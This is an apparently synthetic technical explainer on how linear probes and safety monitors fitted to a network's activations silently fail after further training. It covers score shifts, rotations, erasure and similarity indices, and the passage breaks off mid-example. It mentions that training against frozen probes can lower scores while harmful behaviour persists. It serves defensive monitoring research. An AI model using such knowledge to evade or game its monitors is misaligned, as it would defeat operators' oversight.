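# Finding a concept again in a neural network after further training, and re-anchoring the readouts that depend on it

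## Why a fixed readout can lose its concept when a network keeps learning

A readout is a small function that takes the numbers inside a neural network and returns a score for one concept, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Developers fit a readout to one version of a network and then usually leave it alone. But the network changes when its developers fine-tune it on new data, release a successor, or let it keep learning during use. The old readout then receives numbers it wasn't fitted to. It may work as before, it may fail, or it may still separate inputs cleanly, but by a distinction that is no longer the intended one. Research on finding the concept again in the changed network and re-anchoring the readout to it comes mostly from the study of neural-network representations. AI alignment also has an older discussion of readouts that define a goal.

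### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers), which is the network's activation for that input at that layer. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its output, and training adjusts them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Some developers publish long series of checkpoints. For example, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) takes a readout from the 400,000-step checkpoint of the open language model Apertus-8B and applies it to later checkpoints, up to the last one at 2,627,000 steps.

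Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

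Many concepts appear as directions in a network's representation space: inputs that have the concept lie further along the direction than inputs that lack it. The classic example is from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect many supporting cases, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, as well as counterexamples such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. They argue that the claim that a feature is linear is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. Changing the feature definition alone can change the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear methods told white discs from black ones with 62–75% accuracy, but "my disc" from "your disc" with 99%. A direction measured at one checkpoint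 is therefore established only for that checkpoint, and whether it holds at the next has to be tested.

The usual tool for reading a direction is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to a thermometer: it measures the network at one place without influencing it. For a yes-or-no concept the probe's score for an input x is

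s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h(x) multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. A developer fits the probe by choosing w and b so that labelled examples of the concept score high and other labelled examples score low. A monitor flags x when s(x) reaches a threshold T.

Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, with w = (2, −1), b = −1 and T = 2. A request for bomb-making instructions has the activation (3, 1), so it scores 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4, and the monitor flags it. A request for a cake recipe, at (1, 2), scores −1, and a question about how a famous data breach worked, at (1, 1), scores 0, so the monitor lets both through.

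### Why anyone keeps a readout fixed

Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they need little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using one Claude model as a safety filter for a larger one adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger model. A linear probe reuses activations the network already computes. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google describe probes they built to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed a live deployment. Readouts of this kind can also be nonlinear. A plain linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the attacks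 hidden in very long prompts, and more elaborate probes did far better.

A company that monitors a network with a probe has validated that probe at one threshold. Refitting it requires new labels and validation, and the company may not control when the network is updated, so it keeps the old probe. A readout can also serve as a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to improve its scores on probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, and warns that with a frozen probe the score can fall while the bad behaviour persists. This case is harder than ordinary further training because the optimisation acts directly on the readout.

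The other reason to fix a readout is that it defines an agent's goal. Designers may specify the goal by pointing to a concept in the agent's learned model of the world, and they want the goal to stay the same as the agent's knowledge improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described how this can fail. An agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the original goal may have no definite value in the new model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of what exists. In his worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that there are five. He proposed fitting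 a map between the two models to carry the goal across. He rejected the alternative of defining the goal over raw sensory input, whose format does not change, because designers care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for it.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes a more general version of the difficulty. People value things such as trees and other people's happiness. These are latent variables, meaning quantities that a mind infers from its sense data and never observes directly. The problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to those latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts and a better model of the world contains no ghosts. Trees are a more hopeful case, since the pattern recurs in many places and helps to predict things,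 so even an alien with a very different model could pick it out. Wentworth's problem concerns a human's and an AI's coexisting models, while de Blanc's concerns one agent before and after an upgrade. A network under further training is closer to de Blanc's case, but the mismatch is harder to notice. De Blanc's four-cell goal visibly does not fit a five-cell corridor, whereas a probe's w still has the right length after further training, so w·h(x) + b yields a number whether or not w still matches the concept.

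### Five things further training can do to a concept

Each row gives the old probe's scores in the toy monitor after one kind of change, with w, b and T as before.

| Change to the network | Bomb request | Data-breach question | Cake recipe | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | −1 | Bomb request |
| Direction turns by 90 degrees | −6 | −4 | −6 | Nothing |
| All scores shift by 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Everything |
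| Distinction erased | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Meaning widens | 4 | 3 | −1 | Bomb request, data-breach question |
| Still readable, no longer used | 4 | 0 | −1 | Bomb request |

In the second row every activation has rotated by a quarter turn, so that (3, 1) has become (−1, 3). The bomb request and the cake recipe now get the same score. The information is still there, because turning w in the same way, to (1, 2), restores the original scores of 4, 0 and −1. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every weight matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, so its behaviour cannot rule out such a change. Real training is unlikely to produce so clean a rotation, but frozen probes do lose their concept's direction in practice. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two language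 models and then compressed or fine-tuned the models. He scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For harmful requests, 36% of the test cases lost at least 0.05 of AUC. When he refitted probes for a sample of 42 cases across his monitors, the new ones recovered a median 98% of the loss. So the distinction had mostly survived, although a recovery figure cannot show whether the activations had rotated or changed in a more complicated way.

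A constant upward shift in the scores preserves their order, and therefore the AUC, but pushes harmless requests over the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts flagged) rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Scores can also shift downward. Between two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen monitor caught fell from 74% to 37%. A constant shift is a simplification, since Shire and Kim needed changes in both the mean and the spread of the scores to explain their results.

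Erasure means that no new choice of w and b would help, because the activations for harmful and harmless requests have become indistinguishable. Complete erasure is an extreme case, and examples of partial fading are easier to find. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives one for a different concept, under reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting the linear probe therefore recovered only part of the loss, though a more powerful readout might have recovered more. Alain and Bengio illustrate how information can be present but hard to use by comparing a picture of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture is useful to someone with little time.

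A change of meaning is a different problem, because the concept keeps its name, and perhaps its direction, but covers different inputs. Suppose further training leads the network to treat any explanation of a security breach as a harmful request. The bomb request and the cake recipe still score the same as before, so the probe looks perfect on a test built from such clear cases. Only the score for the disputed example, the question about the data breach, has changed. Developers sometimes make such changes on purpose. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify harmful content, out of their main comparisons because those releases had changed the list of hazards as well as the representation.

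In the last row the scores have not changed, but the rest of the network no longer acts on the distinction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report a case close to this. They found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the first. In Llama 2 they measured a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions, which makes them nearly perpendicular. When they asked the model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed its answer, but adding the refusal direction did not. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) disputes how cleanly the method separates the two. In its reproduction, for 14 of 15 models, at least 95% of the examples that defined "harmful"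 were also requests the model had refused, so a direction fitted to them may read refusal as much as harm. The fifth change may not harm a monitor of incoming requests, since the probe still finds the harmful ones, but it matters to anyone who takes the score as evidence of what the network will do.

How to tell these five apart is a separate problem, and they can occur together.

### Why the change is silent

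When a probe loses its concept, no component raises an error. Duan calls the failure "invisible without remeasurement". The activation has the same number of entries as before, and the probe still returns a score in a plausible range. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the operator still believes that the monitor flags 1% of harmless prompts. Testing the network's ordinary abilities may not reveal the failure either, because a network can keep its behaviour while its internal directions rotate.

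A probe can also stay confident after it stops working, so its confidence gives little warning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added random noise to the activations behind a classifier of toxic comments until its AUC fell to chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. This can happen because a linear probe's confidence depends on how far the score is from zero, and noise can flip a score's sign without making it small. The experiment gives little evidence about how often real updates break probes, because the noise was heavy. By the paper's own formula, noise of 0.028 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to about 0.84 times the length of the activation.

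### What to save before training continues

Most ways of finding a concept again compare the new checkpoint with the old one, and nobody can reconstruct the old one afterwards from the probe alone. Before further training starts, a developer should store:

- The old weights, or failing that the old activations on a fixed set of inputs. Weights are better, because they allow new test inputs later. Duan's cheapest repair needs no labels, but it does need the activations of both checkpoints on the same prompts.
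- Anchor examples: inputs with trusted labels, in their exact wording, together with the written definition behind the labels. These should include disputed examples as well as clear ones. They must also stay out of the training data. Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one fine-tuning set because the prompts also appeared in their test material.
- A large set of ordinary harmless inputs with their old scores. With 1,000 of them, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so a handful of unusual prompts can move it. With 5,000 it sits near the fiftieth.
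- The complete readout. Besides w, b and T this means the layer and the means and standard deviations used to rescale the activations before scoring. It also means the rule for handling tokens, since Duan reads the last token of the prompt while Shire and Kim average over many.
- The input format, including the tokeniser and any standing instructions that the software adds to a prompt. In three of Shire and Kim's updates the text that reached the model changed along with the weights, and they could not separate the two effects.
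- The old network's behaviour on the anchor examples, such as which requests it refused. Without this record, a concept that the network has stopped using looks the same as one that it still uses.

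## Testing the old readout unchanged on the new checkpoint

The most direct way to test an old probe is to apply it, unchanged, to the new checkpoint's activations on the saved anchor examples. The developer should leave out any examples used to fit the probe, because a probe does better on its training data than on new inputs.

1. Run the anchor examples through both checkpoints and record the activations at the probe's layer and token positions.
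2. Score both sets of activations with the frozen probe. Change none of its stored settings.
3. Compare the checkpoints on AUC, on recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and on accuracy at the old threshold. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags. To measure it at a false-positive rate of 1%, set a separate threshold for each checkpoint, so that 1% of the negatives reach it. For accuracy at the old threshold, use T for both checkpoints and count the flagged share of each class.
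4. Fit a new probe to the new checkpoint's activations, with the same layer, training examples and settings as before. Its AUC serves as a ceiling: roughly the best that a linear probe can do there with those labels.

If the frozen probe's AUC falls and the refitted probe's does not, the distinction has survived and only the readout is out of date. If both fall, the distinction has become harder to read, at least for a linear probe. The recovery fraction puts a number on this:

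recovery = (refitted − frozen) / (old − frozen)

The probe's AUC is 0.95 before the update. After the update, the frozen probe's AUC is 0.85 and the refitted probe's is 0.94, so refitting recovers 0.09 of the 0.10 lost, or 90%.

Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral-7B weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, yet the false-positive rate at the old threshold changed by at most 0.3% of its value. Hardware differences are therefore unlikely to explain a large change.

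### What a rotation costs

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives what a frozen probe should lose if further training does nothing but turn the concept's direction. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same spread σ, and their means lie d'σ apart. Then d' measures how well the scores separate the classes. Now draw one random positive and one random negative and subtract their scores. The difference has mean d'σ and spread √2·σ, because the variances of independent scores add. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

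AUC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Next, suppose the two classes form round clouds in activation space, equally spread in every direction, and w points from the centre of the negatives to the centre of the positives. Further training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ, but w stays fixed. The distance between the centres along w shrinks to cos θ times its old value, while the spread along w stays the same because the clouds are round. The frozen probe's d' therefore also falls to cos θ times its old value.

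An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d' of 1.81. A 30° turn reduces d' to 87% of that, or 1.57, which gives an AUC of Φ(1.57/√2), or about 0.87. Under the same assumptions, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is Φ(d' − 2.33).

| Turn | Share of d' kept | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.90 | 30% |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 | 22% |
| 45° | 71% | 0.82 | 15% |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 | 8% |
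| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 1% |

Small turns barely lower the AUC, because the cosine is nearly flat around zero. Starting from an AUC of 0.90, a turn of about 36° lowers it by 0.05. Recall at a low false-positive rate drops sooner and is already down by about a quarter at 30°. Real clouds of activations are not round, so a turn can also bring w into line with a direction in which the activations vary a lot, which adds noise to the scores. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict the loss, but it is a useful reference point for judging a measured one.

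### What AUC leaves out

A constant shift in scores can make a monitor miss many more positives without changing its AUC. Suppose the negatives have mean 0 and the positives mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. AUC is then 0.92, and the monitor flags 84% of positives and 16% of negatives. Now suppose further training lowers every score by 1.5. The ranking of examples doesn't change, so AUC is still 0.92. But the positives now have mean 0.5, and only 31% of them reach the threshold. The false-positive rate has dropped to 0.6%, so an operator who watches only for false alarms would think the monitor had improved.

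Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't reveal this failure either, because it uses a new threshold fitted to the new scores, so the procedure also applies the old threshold. In this example, lowering T to −0.5 repairs the monitor completely.

In practice the two kinds of measure often disagree. In Shire and Kim's 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but a check on AUC flagged none of them. They then looked at 156 combinations of update and layer, where a rule based on AUC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting how many stored harmless prompts reached the old threshold caught 93.6% of those cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others, without any new labels.

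The same stored prompts can be used to set a new threshold. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this on prompts from the original population, the average false-positive rate returned to within a few per cent of its target. Recall did not always recover, because a new threshold can correct a shift in the scores but not a loss of separation between harmful and harmless prompts. After the worst update, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

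### How often frozen probes fail

Duan ran the frozen-probe test on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He fitted five probes for each combination of four concepts and six layers, then updated the models in up to twelve ways, which produced 2,520 usable cases. Some updates quantized the models, storing the weights (and in one version the activations) with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices and adds them to the original weights. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model.

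| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve what the network computes and seems to leave the activations mostly in place, but fine-tuning is not meant to preserve the computation. LoRA damaged almost exactly the same cases whether its weights were kept separate or merged into the base model, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the software applies them.

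The results depended almost as much on the concept as on the update. The last column of the next table gives the AUC calculated from Duan's medians with the formula AUC = Φ(d'/√2). These values are only a rough guide, because the two medians in each row may come from different cases.

| Concept | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Implied share of d' kept |
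|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% | 69% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% | 88% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% | 88% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% | 92% |

The probes for harmful requests and for high-stakes situations kept about the same share of their separation, although the harmful-request probes crossed Duan's threshold far more often. A fixed drop of 0.05 is a larger loss for a probe that starts near 1 than for one that starts near 0.9, so part of the ranking comes from the choice of measure. The personal-information probes stand out on either measure. Duan suggests that such a narrow feature may lie along directions in which the activations vary little, which would make it easy for fine-tuning to displace. He also points out that two of his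 seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

For high-stakes situations, median recall fell by almost 12 percentage points while AUC barely changed. But these recall figures are noisy, because each test set had at most about 150 negatives, so a 1% false-positive rate is only one or two prompts.

In Duan's benchmark, refitting the probes gave a median recovery of 98%, which suggests that most of the damage came from concepts moving. Duan also repaired frozen probes by fitting a map between the checkpoints. In a smaller comparison of 12 cases, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the user's prompt.

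Duan also tried to predict the damage before measuring it, using facts such as the kind of update, the concept, the layer, the old probe's AUC and the distance between the two classes' average activations. He compared the predictor's ranking of the cases with the true ranking by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For an unseen family of updates, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average over similar cases. For an unseen model it was 0.67 against 0.64, which fell short of the margin Duan had set for success, though he had only two models to learn from. If a developer can recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler ways of choosing. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to test first, not to replace the test.

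### A direction that turned without breaking the probe

Tsatsos studied much heavier training and found almost no loss. He fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which are language models before any training as assistants. He then applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

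His prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe but would be unsafe if it asked about a person. He always tested a probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Successor | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
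| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The rotation is the angle between the old and new lines from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring this angle. Without this step, a few very large coordinates dominate the result, and the cosine for a single model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he used.

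The frozen probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. The refitted probe beat it in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. So the frozen probes lost some accuracy relative to the refitted ones, but the concept had become easier to read from the successor checkpoints, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

Tsatsos also compared the losses with those predicted by the cos θ rule. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88–98% of the refitted probes' d', more than the 82–86% the rule predicts. Part of the rotation may lie in directions perpendicular to w, which do not affect the score. He treats this as exploratory because it rests on four models and the chat models did not show the same pattern.

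Distillation rotates directions in general, not only the one for harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average, and most of them turned by amounts similar to the harm direction's 30°. We can therefore infer little from the angle alone about the probe or about whether distillation specifically altered the model's idea of harm.

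The old threshold held up less well than AUC. Tsatsos also tested the probes on a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of benign requests that sound harmful, together with truly toxic ones. At the default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of the benign requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. AUC on these prompts changed by no more than 0.042 and rose on two of the four distilled models.

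### When the refitted probe changes too

In most of Duan's and Tsatsos's cases the ceiling stayed level or rose. It fell in the reinforcement-learning series that Ravulapalli and Chadha describe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The network was a version of the open model Olmo-3-7B, and the concept was a binding between a name and a task. Each prompt contains several such pairs, then distracting text, then a question about which task belongs to one name. The probe picks the task from 25 candidates, so its score is accuracy rather than AUC.

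The frozen probe lost accuracy at each successive checkpoint, falling from 0.864 to 0.714 by the end of the series. Refitting a linear probe on the last checkpoint raised accuracy to 0.792, which recovered 52% of the loss, far below Duan's 98%. About half the loss therefore came from the old probe no longer fitting the model, and the rest remained after refitting.

This is weaker evidence of fading than it appears. In another analysis in the same paper, a refitted probe showed no detectable trend on the same branch of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha also say that their comparison does not separate rotation from loss of information, and that they have not yet released all the files needed to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning does not always change a network this much. In a preliminary run on at least three models trained that way, Tsatsos found that activations were almost identical to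 those of the base models and that the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

The ceiling can also rise during training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the error of fresh probes, each fitted with a million labels, fell from 0.286 early in OLMo-3 7B's pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, further lowered the error of probes for truth. A developer who reuses an old ceiling would miss this improvement and might mistake a frozen probe with a steady AUC for the best available.

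Frozen probes vary widely in how long they last. In an extreme case from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a rotation accounted for only about half of the drift. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* reports that its Apertus-8B readout still had an AUC of 0.74 at the last checkpoint, more than two million steps after the checkpoint it came from. That readout forecasts whether the model will succeed at benchmark questions, a broader target than a single concept. In the same paper, the AUC of a more complex readout, which used LoRA to adjust the network's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as training changed those weights.

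### Why the results differ

Duan found large drops in more than 40% of his fine-tuning cases, while Tsatsos found none after much heavier training. Their results are closer for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe lookalikes, where both used the same XSTest prompts. These were Duan's most stable probes, with a median loss of only 0.005. Most of his large drops were for concepts that Tsatsos did not test.

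But reusing XSTest probes unchanged is not always safe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples. The AUC of frozen XSTest probes fell by roughly 0.08–0.10.

How well an old readout works on the new checkpoint may depend on the layer. Tsatsos picked the layer that best separated his training prompts, whereas Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, and Bakker and Louizos averaged over layers. In Shire and Kim's study, AUC changed by at most 0.006 at the layer they had selected beforehand, but it fell by as much as 0.106 at others. Layers that are good for reading a concept may also be more stable under further training. Layer choice cannot fully explain the differences between these studies, though, because Tsatsos checked every layer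 with a simpler readout and found a worst loss of 0.030.

The studies also took activations from different tokens. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, which usually belongs to the fixed text that the software adds around a user's message. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain request. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a reason to expect this choice to matter. He asked base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, he copied activations between checkpoints to find which ones carried the change in answers. From the middle layers onward, the activations that did so were at positions after the text, not in the text itself. A probe on the final token therefore reads from the part of the prompt where post-training has the larger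 effect.

Shire and Kim found some evidence of the same effect. One update raised the frozen probe's AUC by 0.003 when they averaged over tokens, but lowered it by 0.048 when they read only the last position. But they had also selected the layer again, so the token position may not be the only cause of the difference.

The kind of training may also explain why Duan's and Tsatsos's results differ. Duan started from finished chat models and trained them on narrow tasks, while Tsatsos's successors came from broad training of base models. The amount of training does not reliably predict the damage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25. Fine-tuning on a safety dataset moved the rate more than five times as far off target, on a logarithmic scale, as fine-tuning on general instructions.

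None of these studies varies the model, layer, tokens, concept and training one at a time, so we don't know how much each affects the result. Scoring Duan's fine-tuned models at the best layer, once with his token rule and once with Tsatsos's, would show how much the choice of tokens matters in those models. Until the factors are tested separately, a good result from one combination is weak evidence about another.

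### What a passed test leaves unshown

A frozen probe can pass this test even if the network's concept has changed for disputed examples. AUC averages over all pairs of one positive and one negative, so a small group of examples has little effect on it. Suppose AUC is 0.98, and 5% of the negatives are disputed examples, such as questions about how a past data breach worked. If further training leads the network to treat these questions as harmful, they will score like the positives, and AUC will fall to 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.956. This drop of 0.024 is only about half of what Duan counts as large, even though the answer has changed for every disputed example. Scoring those examples as a separate group would reveal the change.

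The probe's scores may also depend on little more than the words of the prompt. A classifier that sees only the text gives the same scores before and after any update, so it would pass the frozen-probe test without measuring anything about the network. Tsatsos therefore fitted text-only classifiers to the same prompts. The best of them, which counts short strings of letters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878–0.931 of the base models' probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, against 0.669–0.840 for the probes. The margin on OR-Bench was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, so that probe's stability there is weak evidence that the network's representation of harm has stayed in place. Much of what the probe detects could be alarming vocabulary.

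Testing only on anchor examples from a single source can also hide failures on other prompts. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the monitor caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even on the base models before any update. A monitor can therefore stay accurate on the anchor examples at every later checkpoint and still miss most of the harmful requests that real users send.

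A readout can also pass a small test even though its performance has dropped. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the measured change in AUC was −0.003, but the 95% interval extended to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that his intervals are too narrow because his test groups share training data. The result is therefore compatible with a loss close to Duan's threshold.

Finally, the test does not show that the network acts on the distinction. In Laubrock's experiments, probes separated human-written from AI-written texts well, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made those answers worse on average, lowering their d' by 0.34. For statements with a negation, post-training instead corrected several models that had answered badly, although probes could already tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model.

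## Comparing whole layers with similarity indices such as CKA and CCA

A similarity index compares all of a layer's activations at the old checkpoint with all of them at the new one, over the same inputs, and gives a single score, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical, apart from changes such as rotation that the index ignores). Unlike testing a frozen probe, which takes labelled examples and covers one concept at a time, it needs no labels, so a developer can compute it for every layer of every checkpoint. But one concept usually accounts for only a small part of a layer's activity, so the score can stay close to 1 even after the layer no longer represents the concept.

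### Computing the indices for two checkpoints

1. Run the same n inputs through both checkpoints and record the activations at the same layer and token position. Stack them into two matrices, X for the old checkpoint and Y for the new one, with a row for each input and a column for each of the layer's d coordinates.
2. Subtract its mean from every column.
3. Compute the index from X and Y.
4. Do the same for a reference pair, such as two earlier checkpoints between which the probe kept working. This shows how much the score varies when nothing is wrong.

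In the formulas below, Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is based on the similarities between inputs. At each checkpoint, the dot products between every pair of activations form a table, and linear CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) popularized CKA for neural networks. CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which several older indices failed to do.

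Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one set of activations onto the other:

distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. Dividing X by ‖X‖ and Y by ‖Y‖ normalises the similarity to ‖XᵀY‖* / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖), which lies between 0 and 1.

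Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) pairs up readouts. The first pair is the readout w of the old activations and the readout v of the new ones whose scores, Xw and Yv, have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. Each later pair has the highest correlation possible for scores uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs. Mean CCA is the average over all d pairs:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d) / d

Two variants of CCA give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) discards the directions in which the activations vary least and runs CCA on the rest. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) replaces the plain average of the correlations ρᵢ with Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute dot products between the columns of X and the i-th score vector Xwᵢ, scaled to length 1. This weight is larger for readouts that account for more of the old activations.

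| Index | Score unchanged by a rotation? | By rescaling all coordinates equally? | By any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Normalised Procrustes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| PWCCA | Not in general | Yes | Not in general |

An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it flattens none. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues describe the dispute over whether a similarity index should ignore such maps. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer could undo the map, leaving the network's behaviour the same. The objections are that stretching affects training, and that CCA treats all full-rank activations as equivalent when a layer has more coordinates than there are inputs.

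Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of similarity index matters less than it appears to. They prove that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and match up to a linear map at adjacent layers, their individual coordinates must match too. This result may not apply during further training, because a large network may be far from minimal and a developer may want to monitor a concept that the training task does not require.

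### A deleted concept and a score of 0.996

Suppose a layer has three independent coordinates with variances 10, 5 and 1, and the third represents the concept. Further training erases the concept by setting the third coordinate to zero for every input, and leaves the other two unchanged.

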